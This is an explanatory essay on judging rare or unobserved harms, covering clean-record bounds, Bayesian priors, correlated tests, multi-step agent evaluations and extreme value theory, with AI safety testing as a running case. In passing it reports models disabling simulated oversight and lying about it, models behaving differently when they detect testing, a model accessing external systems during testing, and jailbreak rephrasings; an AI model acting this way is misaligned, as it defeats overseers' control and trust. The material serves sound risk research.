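# Judging harms that cannot be observed before they occur: extrapolation from models and partial data

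## What it means to have evidence of a harm that has not happened

Most judgements of risk start from a count. Insurers count house fires and hospitals count infections, then divide by the number of houses or patients to get a rate. An unobserved harm is one of a kind or size that has not yet occurred, so there are no cases to count. Estimating how likely it is requires extrapolation, which means drawing conclusions about cases outside the observed range. Engineers do this for reactor accidents, toxicologists for low doses of chemicals, and governments now do it for advanced AI systems. They work from records without failures, smaller accidents, models of how a system breaks, physical theory, tests on animals or weaker systems, trend lines and expert opinion.

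How far a government may rely on such reasoning became a practical question in California in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most capable AI models, and asked three scholars for advice on what to do next. The advice came in June 2025 as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that evidence-based policy can draw on predictions from historical cases, modelling, simulation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), as well as on observed harms. They read "evidence" more broadly than is usual in medicine, where randomised trials are often possible, because AI does not yet have equally strong scientific foundations. They point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm.

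The atomic bomb is about as easy a case as one could pick for judging a harm in advance. Before the first bomb test in 1945, physicists already knew that splitting one uranium nucleus releases about 200 million electronvolts. A kilogram of uranium-235 holds about 2.6 × 10²⁴ nuclei, so splitting them all would release roughly 8 × 10¹³ joules, or 20,000 tonnes of TNT. Working out what share would really split was much harder, but the physicists had tested the underlying theory and measured its inputs in the laboratory, and everyone knew what explosives do to cities.

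Even a good theory gives only a range of outcomes until its inputs are measured. For a new pathogen, standard epidemic equations can predict anything from an outbreak that soon dies out to a pandemic, depending on how many people each case infects. Measuring that number narrows the range. It is worse to have measurements but no tested theory, because nobody knows which curve to draw through them. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) gives an example from toxicology, where researchers control the dose exactly but still disagree about whether the curve linking dose to illness is concave, convex or straight at low doses.

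We have a limited understanding of advanced AI and limited means of measuring it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a synthesis that over 100 experts helped to produce, that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably and that the inner workings of models remain poorly understood. Bommasani and colleagues call current techniques for evaluating AI nascent and ad hoc.

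The bomb example is also limited because we can use physics to determine what a weapon would do if it went off, but not how likely anyone is to set one off.

### Risk and probability

A risk, then, has several parts. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, build their definition from three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set:

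R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}

Kaplan and Garrick reject the common shorthand for risk, "probability times consequence". A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and the certainty of one death have the same product, but few people would treat them alike. Kaplan and Garrick instead sort the scenarios by damage and add up the probabilities, starting with the worst scenario. The running total at each level of damage is the probability of at least that much damage. These totals form a curve, and the end with the largest and rarest events is called the tail.

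The European Union's AI Act defines risk as a "combination" of probability and severity but does not specify how to combine them. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that anyone who multiplies the two may class an extreme but improbable harm as minimal risk.

Any list of scenarios leaves some out. Critics made this complaint about the Reactor Safety Study, a 1970s American study of nuclear accidents, and Kaplan and Garrick concede the point. They propose adding a category for all the scenarios nobody thought of and asking what evidence bears on its probability. That evidence always includes the fact that no such scenario has occurred yet. How strong this fact is as evidence depends on how long and how widely people have run the system. It may be strong evidence for a reactor design with decades of operation, but it is very weak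 for an AI model released last month.

Probability has two meanings. A frequency is the share of repeated trials in which something happens. A degree of belief is how confident someone is, given what they know, and it applies to one-off events as well. Kaplan and Garrick connect the two with a basket of a thousand numbered coupons. Giving a horse a 0.632 probability of winning means being as confident that it will win as one would be of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. Where data are missing, they see no alternative to degrees of belief, though critics doubt that such numbers deserve much weight in AI policy. Kaplan adds that the number should follow from the evidence, so two people with the same total knowledge must arrive at the same probability. But Bommasani and colleagues describe AI experts who look at the same partial evidence and place the most serious harms anywhere from a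 few months to decades away. Either these experts differ in their background knowledge or the evidence is too thin to determine much, and probably both are true.

Uncertainty also comes from two sources. One is chance variation, or aleatoric uncertainty, which is why even someone who knows everything about a fair die cannot predict the next throw. The other is lack of knowledge, or epistemic uncertainty, such as not knowing whether the die is loaded, which more throws would reduce. Kaplan's preferred format separates the two by drawing a probability curve over the possible frequencies. For example, an analyst might estimate that a type of plant fails once in 10,000 years, but that the true rate probably lies between once in 1,000 and once in 100,000 years. The failure rate describes chance variation, and the range around it describes what the analyst doesn't know. For unobserved harms, lack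 of knowledge is usually the larger source of uncertainty.

Suppose a hundred laboratory animals receive a dose and none falls ill. Kaplan comments that this experiment rules out some values of the true rate without showing what the true rate is. If the rate were one in ten, the chance of a hundred healthy animals would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, about 1 in 38,000, so one can safely reject a rate that high. But the same result has a 90% chance if the rate is one in a thousand and a 99.9% chance if it is one in a hundred thousand, so it is hardly evidence for one of those rates over the other. The experiment supports a bound, a limit that the probability is unlikely to exceed given the evidence, but not an estimate of the probability. In particular, it doesn't show that the probability is zero, although Gasiola and colleagues note that one can argue this way from observed frequencies alone. They add that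 a company that equated "never observed" with "probability zero" would benefit most from collecting as little data as possible.

Estimating the chance of a new event from frequencies also requires a reference class, the set of past cases used for the estimate. Kaplan and Garrick recall that people in Los Angeles once put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. The man would have said that reaching in was not risky, because he had done it for years without harm. Anyone who knew about the snake would have put that morning in a different class. A new AI model belongs both to the class of new software products, of which there are millions, and to the class of systems more capable than any before them, which by definition have no track record at that level.

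Often the evidence comes from a stand-in, such as a mouse for a person or a test for real use. The conclusion then depends on a transfer assumption, which is that what holds for the stand-in also holds in the case of interest. For AI this assumption is shaky. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that results in tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. One AI system placed in the top 3% of picoCTF 2025, a hacking contest at high-school level, but solved none of the challenges in PlaidCTF, a professional one. Pre-release tests can also underestimate ability. Outside groups have reportedly drawn stronger hacking abilities out of some models than those tests had found, by giving the models better supporting software.

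### Per interaction, per day, per year

People who agree on the facts may put the probability that a chatbot causes serious harm at one in a billion or close to certainty, depending on which event they mean. Gasiola and colleagues explain this with a weather forecast. A 40% chance of rain may mean that it rained at some point on four in ten similar days. It may also mean a 40% chance of rain at any given minute, in which case rain at some point during the day is nearly certain.

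For AI the gap between such definitions is enormous. Suppose each interaction carries a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a serious harm. Over a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), so a single exchange per user per day already makes a billion exchanges a day. Then:

expected events per day = 10⁹ interactions × 10⁻⁹ per interaction = 1

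If the interactions are independent, the chance of at least one event on a given day is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%. The expected number over a year is 365, and a year with none is practically impossible. Without independence, the expected number stays the same but the 63% no longer holds. If the harm comes from a single flaw that many people exploit once someone has posted instructions, the events come in clusters separated by long quiet periods, so a quiet month is much weaker evidence of safety.

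Both figures are correct. Someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot a question needs the chance per interaction, and a regulator needs the number per year. A developer who can choose which to report will find the chance per interaction more flattering. Gasiola and colleagues call this sort of choice "risk hacking" and suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations.

A probability of harm needs to specify the size of the harm as well as the period. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* warns that the company's other main safety document, the Preparedness Framework, may use different definitions of catastrophic risk. Two probabilities of "catastrophe" from the same company might therefore refer to different events.

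### Three kinds of unobserved harm

Unobserved harms vary widely in how closely they resemble recorded events. Such a harm may be a larger version of a known event, the result of a known mechanism that nothing has yet triggered, or the result of a system that does not yet exist.

**Larger versions of known events** are the future harms for which we have the most evidence. A town with a century of flood records may not have seen its worst flood, but it has seen plenty of smaller ones. Similarly, AI-enabled scams, non-consensual intimate images and AI-assisted cyberattacks already happen. Bengio and colleagues count harms from AI-generated media and cybersecurity among the risks with robust empirical evidence. That is a recent change, at least for hacking. Bommasani and colleagues, who drew on the previous edition of the same international report, listed it among risks with unclear but growing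 evidence. There is still better evidence that these harms happen than of how bad they can get. Systematic data on the prevalence and severity of AI-enabled scams and fake images remain limited. Nobody can say with confidence whether AI has raised the overall number of cyberattacks, since better detection would also raise the count.

**Known mechanisms never yet triggered** are cases where people understand the individual steps but have not seen the whole sequence happen. The standard AI example is a novice who builds a biological weapon with a model's help. Pathogens kill, and Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. The doubtful part is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with access to an AI system. Early studies found little or none, but they were small, their participants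 may have been unrepresentative, and the models have since improved. A later study found that models without the relevant safeguards gave substantial uplift over internet access alone. All of this evidence comes from stand-in tasks, because laws and treaties restrict tests of actual weapon-building. A novice would also still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures.

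In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models might meaningfully help novices. The developers had not established a low enough upper limit on the risk, but this is easily mistaken for an estimate that an attack was likely.

A cyberattack that AI carries out from start to finish was also an unobserved harm until 2026. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported one; the nearest case was an intrusion in which AI did 80–90% of the work and people stepped in at critical decisions. In July, the security firm Sysdig said it had documented a ransomware operation that an AI agent ran with no human directly steering it (*Researchers uncover first fully autonomous AI ransomware attack*, The News International, 2026). In November, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto,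 2026) reported that the hackers had used a system dubbed exploit_agent. The two claims to be first conflict unless the companies define the event differently, but on either account the harm was observed by the end of the year.

**Harms from systems that do not yet exist** require the most extrapolation. The main AI case is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. According to Bengio and colleagues, this would require systems that can undermine control, have a propensity to do so, and are deployed in a way that gives them the opportunity. The direct evidence comes mostly from laboratories. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. In such experiments, the models typically failed in basic ways or the researchers caught them.

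Anyone who infers a future catastrophe from these results has to assume that they carry over from the laboratory to the world and from present models to later ones. Bengio and colleagues find the evidence insufficient to determine reliably whether and how today's capabilities and propensities would scale to loss of control. They also judged that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control, but their evidence stops at December 2025. The United Nations panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, the length grows three- to eightfold in a year, so the judgement that systems lack the necessary capabilities needs checking again.

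There have also been precursors, events that went part of the way to a serious accident. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after an unreleased model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). This is evidence about how well one company contained one model. We can't estimate a rate of loss of control from it, because nobody knows what fraction of such escapes would go further.

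## What a record without failures can show

A clean record is a series of tests or a period of operation in which nobody saw a failure, as with the hundred healthy animals. Such a record puts an upper bound on the failure rate, and a shortcut called the rule of three gives that bound.

### The rule of three

Suppose that each of *n* tests has the same probability *p* of failing, whatever happens in the others. The chance of no failures at all is then (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance shrinks as p grows, and the bound is the value of p at which it reaches 5%:

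(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So

p ≈ 3/n

For the hundred animals, the bound is about 3%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does the same calculation for public test sets that developers use to support safety claims about AI models. If a model gives no harmful answers to the 520 prompts in one of these sets, AdvBench, the 95% bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. The largest set Kaur reviews has 2,100 items, which lowers the bound to 0.14%, or 1 in 701. A bound of one in a million would take three million prompts.

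The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a record without failures would occur less than 5% of the time. The probability that the true rate is below the bound may not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible each rate was before the test.

### How much the prior matters

Bayesian statistics combines the record with the analyst's prior, which is how strongly they believed in each possible harm rate beforehand. It weights each belief by the chance that the rate would have produced the observed record. Suppose a model's harm rate is either 1 in 200 or 1 in 100,000. The chance of seeing no harm in 520 prompts is 7% at the higher rate and 99% at the lower one. After such a test, an optimist who began 90% sure of the lower rate is more than 99% sure of it, while a sceptic who began 10% sure is 60% sure. Both have reasoned correctly from the same test, but the optimist should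 now expect an average harm rate of about 1 in 20,000 and the sceptic about 1 in 500.

Even priors meant to represent ignorance give different bounds. After 520 clean tests, the uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, gives a bound of 0.57%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 0.37%. This difference is small compared with the effect a strong prior opinion can have.

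### Failure rates too low to test

Software engineers faced the limits of failure-free records in the early 1990s, when computers were taking over the controls of aircraft. A common requirement for airliners was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure.

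They asked what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude from t₀ hours without failure. Under their model of ignorance, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Without a strong prior, a system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again. For even odds of another billion hours, the observer must already have watched a billion hours without a failure, which is about 114,000 years. A strong prior shortens the wait only by assuming the conclusion. In one example, someone who tests for a thousand hours and wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours must believe roughly that before testing starts.

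Even when many copies of a system are tested at once, the first failure can take too long to appear. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for the first failure is over a million years with one copy and still 114 years with 10,000.

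Extrapolating from the faults that engineers have already fixed doesn't help much either. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend line to data on a program whose chance of failing on any one input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over six rounds of debugging. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Engineers tend to find the faults that cause frequent failures early, which leaves the ones that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

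A structural engineer can learn more than a failure-free record shows by overloading a bridge. If it holds 100 tonnes, it will hold 50. Software generally can't be tested this way, because its failures come from particular combinations of inputs rather than from too much load.

The rule of three also applies to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculate in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than just bounding it, would take 8.8 billion miles and about 96 deaths. Injuries and crashes are much more common, so a few million miles would be enough to test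 those rates.

A larger fleet would finish sooner. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, notes that 10,000 cars would cover the distance in six weeks, and concludes that widespread deployment will be the true test. But the public would then bear the risk while the evidence comes in. Chatbots accumulate use even faster. At a billion exchanges a day, three days without a failure would bound the failure rate at one in a billion if the developer could be sure of hearing about every failure, but developers rarely learn what a user did with an answer.

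### Conservative Bayesian inference

Because a strong prior can affect the result so much, it matters how much of it an analyst can justify. An analyst could rarely defend an exact degree of belief for every possible death rate of a new car, but might be able to defend a single statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the design met its target". In conservative Bayesian inference, the analyst starts from such a statement, considers every prior consistent with it, and reports the least favourable result.

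Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to Kalra and Paddock's example. Their imaginary manufacturer aims for cars a hundred times safer than human drivers and is 90% confident of having succeeded. The claim to prove is only that the cars are as safe as human drivers. In the least favourable prior, the 90% sits exactly at the target and no better. The other 10% sits just above the human death rate, because cars that are only slightly too dangerous are the hardest to catch by testing. After n miles without a death, the odds that the cars are safe enough are:

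odds = (0.9 / 0.1) × e^(n(p − ε))

If a manufacturer starts out 90% confident that its cars meet its target death rate per mile rather than matching the human rate, the odds are 9 to 1. They must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence, which takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If the manufacturer starts out only 10% confident, the odds begin at 1 to 9 and the distance needed is 476 million miles. No distance can support a claim that the cars are better than the target, because the manufacturer's initial statement doesn't cover lower rates.

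The method also covers updates, which matter for products that change every few months. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles. If engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million clean miles, and if they are 80% sure, about 170 million. Zhao and colleagues explain that this last figure exceeds the 69 million the old version needed from scratch because the old version's figure relied on 90% confidence in its design, whereas the new version's relies only on the weaker claim that it is probably no worse than the old.

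The opening statement therefore needs evidence to support it. For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from the record of similar systems and from simple backup mechanisms, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can check by conventional means. Advanced AI models have less support of this kind. The filters that block their harmful answers often rely on machine learning too, and there is no long history of comparable models to provide a success rate.

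An operator can use the method to release a product in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes an approach by Bishop and colleagues called "confidence bootstrapping", in which the operator limits exposure at first and expands it as safe operation tightens the conservative forecast for the next period. Some people still bear risk, but fewer do while there is little evidence.

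### When the tests are not independent

The rule of three multiplies the same probability n times, which is correct only if the tests are independent. Test prompts for AI models usually aren't independent, because developers write a modest number of templates and produce many variations on each, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the next.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for clustered samples, the design effect:

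1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a cluster and ρ is the correlation within it. Kaur calculates that clusters of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 give a design effect of 3.4. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then be equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the bound would rise from 0.57% to roughly 2%. This is a first approximation, and Kaur recommends modelling the clusters directly for published figures.

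Correlation between tests can shrink the effective sample. Worse, if an analyst suspects correlation, a growing record without failures can eventually reduce their confidence, as Salako and Zhao (2022) found in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. In their example, an analyst is 75% sure that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. The analyst also slightly suspects that the tests tend to pass or fail together. As tests without failures accumulate, the analyst's confidence rises for a while and then falls.

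The reason is that the record becomes too good. A system that fails exactly once in 100,000 independent tests has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing a million of them. Now suppose that the tests are perfectly correlated, so that they all pass or all fail. Even a system that fails once in 10,000 uses would pass the lot with 99.99% probability. After a million clean tests, the second explanation is far more likely than it was at the start. In practice it would mean that the tests were too easy, or that whoever checked the results was missing failures. (Humanity's survival so far has this problem in an extreme form, since nobody would be left to record a failure.)

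Salako and Zhao analyze the worst case. The decline disappears if the system might have no faults, because a fault-free system passes every test, but their formula still limits confidence. Someone who is 70% sure that a system is fault-free, and who thinks there is a 10% probability that the tests are positively correlated, can never be more than about 87.5% confident under this worst-case reasoning, however long the record.

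A few isolated failures can be more reassuring than none. They show that the tests can detect failures and that failures do not come in long bursts, so confidence can approach certainty with enough further testing. However, each failure also greatly increases the amount of testing required. Salako and Muhammad show that recording failures without their type, such as a false alarm or a missed danger, can lead to dangerously optimistic claims even when the analyst is trying to be conservative.

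### Clean records in tests of AI models

Developers regularly report that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, found no misbehavior. Kaur measures the strength of this evidence with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way.

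Take a dangerous model to be one that gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000, and an acceptable one to have half that rate. For 520 clean prompts the ratio is

(0.999 / 0.9995)⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.77

Someone who thought the two equally likely would lower the probability of danger from 50% to about 44%. The evidence is weak partly because a model with half the harm rate is hard to tell apart from the dangerous one. But comparing the dangerous model with one that never gives a harmful answer still lowers the ratio only to 0.59.

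For more common harms the same test is informative. If the dangerous rate is 1 in 100 and the acceptable one 1 in 200, the ratio is about 0.07, and the probability of danger falls from 50% to 7%. Kaur's figures for the chance that a model passes a test with no harmful answers, assuming independent prompts, show how quickly this changes:

| True harm rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
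|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Below a certain harm rate, no practical test of this kind is large enough. Kaur assumes that a developer can run at most 100,000 independent prompts and asks only that a clean record halve the odds of danger, again comparing a harm rate with half that rate. The limit is then about 1.4 in 100,000. Below it, Kaur argues, developers should stop building larger test sets and rely on other kinds of evidence. A developer who could run a million independent prompts would lower the limit tenfold. Generating a million prompts is easy enough now, but making them independent is harder.

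Halving the odds is also a low standard. The right standard depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing a dangerous model is a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one. Kaur calculates that a clean record would have to cut this regulator's odds a hundredfold, which takes 915 prompts for a harm rate of 1 in 100 and about 92,000 for a rate of 1 in 10,000.

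For 520 prompts and the same comparison, Kaur finds that a single failure outweighs a clean record only at harm rates below about 1 in 750, though critics of safety testing sometimes assume it always does. At 1 in 1,000, one harmful answer multiplies the odds of danger by 1.54, while a clean record multiplies them by 0.77, a somewhat smaller change. At 1 in 100,000, one harmful answer nearly doubles the odds, and a clean record changes them almost not at all.

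At 1 in 100 the order reverses. A dangerous model would be expected to give about five harmful answers in 520, so it would be unlikely to give none. Even exactly one harmful answer lowers the probability of danger from 50% to about 13%, because an acceptable model would be expected to give two or three. This comparison applies only to rates. One reproducible example is enough to show that a model can produce, say, working instructions for a weapon, but no number of refusals can show that it can't.

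Kaur's most useful point for test designers is that how well each trial separates dangerous models from acceptable ones matters more than the number of prompts. If a team of experts runs a full campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure against a new model gives a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide the same evidence, assuming harm rates of 1 in 1,000 for dangerous models and 1 in 2,000 for acceptable ones. If the team instead succeeded against 90% of both kinds, its failure would provide no evidence about whether the new model is dangerous, even though its success rate against dangerous models is the same. These percentages are illustrative. To measure real ones, developers would have to try their methods on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur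 says they often have such a model available, but almost none publish the result.

What counts as one trial also matters. A hundred messages from one expert, each adapted to the last reply, are one campaign rather than a hundred independent tests. Kaur gives the report on Anthropic's Claude 2, an early chatbot, as an example of a muddled count. It listed 4 flagged prompts out of 328, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers cannot work out the rate per response, which is what users would experience.

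### Tasks that take several steps

An AI agent may have to complete a series of steps to cause harm, such as renting a server, installing software on it and then obtaining money. Evaluators often test these steps, or milestones, separately by placing the agent at the start of each one and checking whether it completes it. In these tests, a clean record means that the agent never succeeded.

In 2024 Phuong and colleagues published such a test of two Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra. On one task, both models failed all ten unaided attempts at each of four milestones. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) asked how many attempts an agent with this record could make in the real world before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. They can guarantee 169 attempts (185 with a computer-assisted proof) if every failure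 sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

If the agent has the same chance p of passing each milestone, the 40 failures give an upper bound of 8.8% for p (the solution to (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.025). An agent that loses everything when it fails has to pass all four milestones in a row, and at that bound the probability of doing so is 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. Such a run could begin at 166 places in 169 attempts, and the probabilities for all 166 add up to 1%.

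If an agent keeps its progress, its four successes can come on any of its attempts. Exactly four successes can be arranged in 210 ways over ten attempts, and the chance of at least four is about 0.8%. With eleven attempts, the chance is above 1%.

While the risk is small, doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk from an agent that has to start again after each failure, but multiplies it by about sixteen if the agent keeps its progress through four milestones. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that, to show that the risk over a million attempts is at most 1 in 10,000, evaluators would need about 1,200 failed test runs in the first case and 16 million in the second. Real agents can often keep files, passwords and working code after a failed step, so many of the tasks that evaluators worry about are probably closer to the second case.

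Both calculations assume that an agent's chance of passing each milestone is never higher in use than it was in the test, whatever happened at earlier steps. The test does not check this transfer assumption, which fails if one hidden cause affects several steps. Suppose an agent passes each of two milestones in 1 in 100 cases, but always in the same cases, perhaps because a particular user knows how to instruct it. It then completes both in 1 in 100 cases, while multiplying the two rates gives 1 in 10,000. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also cite Højmark and colleagues (2024), who found that estimates built from milestones can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

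### Differences between test and use

Littlewood and Strigini warned that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs a program will receive in operation, and that nobody knew how to predict reliability in one environment from tests in another. Kaur makes the point mathematically for AI models. Suppose all of a model's harmful answers come from one kind of request, which is very rare in the test and common in use. A test of any size can then find no harmful answers, and the model can still do harm most of the time in use. Without an assumption linking the test to use, a record without failures places no upper limit on the harm rate after release.

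Kaur compared the wording of two public test sets with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. A test of resistance to attack should look different from ordinary use, since most users are not attacking the chatbot, so this gap is weaker evidence against the test sets than it sounds. The useful comparison would be with real attackers' requests, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

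Attackers also adapt to the test. Once a developer has trained a model to refuse a known set of requests, attackers try the same requests in the past tense, in another language, in code or as part of a role-play. Kaur cites published attacks of all four kinds. Even without an attacker, a model that can detect when it is being tested may behave differently in use. Testing another million prompts of the original kind would tighten the bound on the failure rate for those prompts, but it would not reduce the uncertainty about the new kinds.

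## Estimating rare large events from frequent small ones

A record without a catastrophe may contain many smaller events of the same kind. Clean-record bounds use only the fact that nothing failed, but the sizes of the smaller events also show how quickly events become rarer as size increases. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, extends this pattern past the largest event on record. Hydrologists use it for floods and insurers for very large claims, and AI researchers have begun to use it for rare misbehaviour in language models.

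### From a flood record to a thousand-year level

Suppose a town has measured the height of its river every day for decades. An analyst picks a high threshold, discards every measurement below it, and calculates how far each remaining measurement is above it. These amounts are called excesses. If one storm keeps the river high for several days, the analyst usually counts only the peak, because the heights on those days are not independent.

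The analyst then fits a curve to the excesses, the generalised Pareto distribution. It gives the probability that an excess is larger than x:

Pr(excess > x) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape ξ sets how fast larger ones become rare. At ξ = 0 the formula turns into e^(−x/σ). From the fitted curve the analyst reads off the level that the river should exceed once in N years on average. If there is one excess a year, that is the x whose probability is 1/N:

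x_N = (σ/ξ)(N^ξ − 1), or σ ln N when ξ = 0

With a scale of 1, three plausible shapes give these heights above the threshold:

| Shape ξ | 10-year level | 100-year level | 1,000-year level | 10,000-year level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| 0 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 9.9 | 23 | 50 |

A negative shape implies a ceiling at −σ/ξ, which is 5 here, while a shape of zero or more implies none. The ten-year levels differ by less than a factor of two, so all three curves may fit a few decades of data tolerably well. The highest thousand-year level, however, is six times the lowest.

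The amount of data needed to tell the curves apart depends on the standard error of the estimated shape, which in large samples is about (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of excesses. If the true shape is 0, thirty years of data with one excess per year give a 95% interval of roughly −0.36 to 0.36, which includes both of the other shapes. Narrowing the interval to ±0.2 takes about a century at that rate.

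(A thousand-year level is an average, and the river may exceed it next spring. The chance of at least one exceedance is about 5% in fifty years and 63% in a thousand.)

### What the theorem guarantees

Analysts use this curve because of a theorem from the 1970s. Under mild conditions, as the threshold rises towards the largest possible value, the distribution of the suitably rescaled excesses approaches a generalised Pareto distribution. The analyst therefore doesn't need to know what distribution the river heights follow.

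But the theorem is a result about a limit, and it does not specify how high the threshold must be. If the threshold is too low, ordinary high water shapes the curve, and if it is too high, hardly any data remain. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) reviews more than 40 procedures for making this choice, which suggests that none has settled the matter. Convergence to the limit can also be very slow. For data from a bell curve, the limiting shape is 0, but Belzile and Davison note that the fitted shape is negative in practice. An analyst who took that fit literally would infer a ceiling that the bell curve does not have.

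Even thousands of observations can leave the shape parameter uncertain. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (Belzile and Davison, 2020) analysed the ages of 3,836 Italians who had lived to at least 105. A negative shape would mean that human life has a fixed upper limit. The estimated limit was 142 years, with a 95% interval from about 129 to 214. When the analysis included only people who passed 106½, the interval widened to 125 to 300. For thresholds above 107, the data could not rule out a shape of 0, which would mean no limit.

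The theorem also assumes that future events follow the same distribution as past ones. Sea levels in Venice have risen since the record began in 1887, so Belzile and Davison let the typical annual maximum rise along a straight line before estimating the chance of another flood like that of 1966. Their estimate assumes that the trend will continue and that the spread around it will stay the same.

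Such a fit can fail badly, as it did for rainfall on the coast of Venezuela. Coles and Pericchi (2003), in *Anticipating catastrophes through extreme value modelling*, report that simple extreme value methods had given no particular cause for concern before December 1999, when more than 410 mm fell in a single day, almost three times the previous maximum in the daily record. Landslides and floods killed an estimated 30,000 people. A fit to the annual maxima up to 1998 implied that this much rain would fall in a day about once in 18 million years.

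If that figure were right, the chance of seeing the event within forty years would have been about 1 in 450,000, so the sensible conclusion is that the curve was wrong. More sophisticated models gave much more reasonable estimates. There had also been warnings outside the analysed series. A neighbouring station recorded 529 mm in one day during floods in February 1951.

### Power laws and infinite means

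When the shape parameter ξ is positive, the far tail follows a power law. The probability of exceeding a size x is proportional to x^(−α), where α = 1/ξ, so every tenfold increase in size divides that probability by the same factor, 10^α. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the tail is a straight line. An exponential tail, with ξ = 0, falls much faster. If its scale is 1, going from a size of 10 to a size of 100 divides the probability by e⁹⁰, or about 10³⁹.

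The two kinds of tail also differ in how far an event is likely to exceed a high level once it has passed it. With an exponential tail, the average excess is the same at any high level, but with a shape of 0.3 it grows by 0.43 for each unit the level rises. With the second tail, a planner who sees a storm pass the old record should expect it to beat the record by a wide margin.

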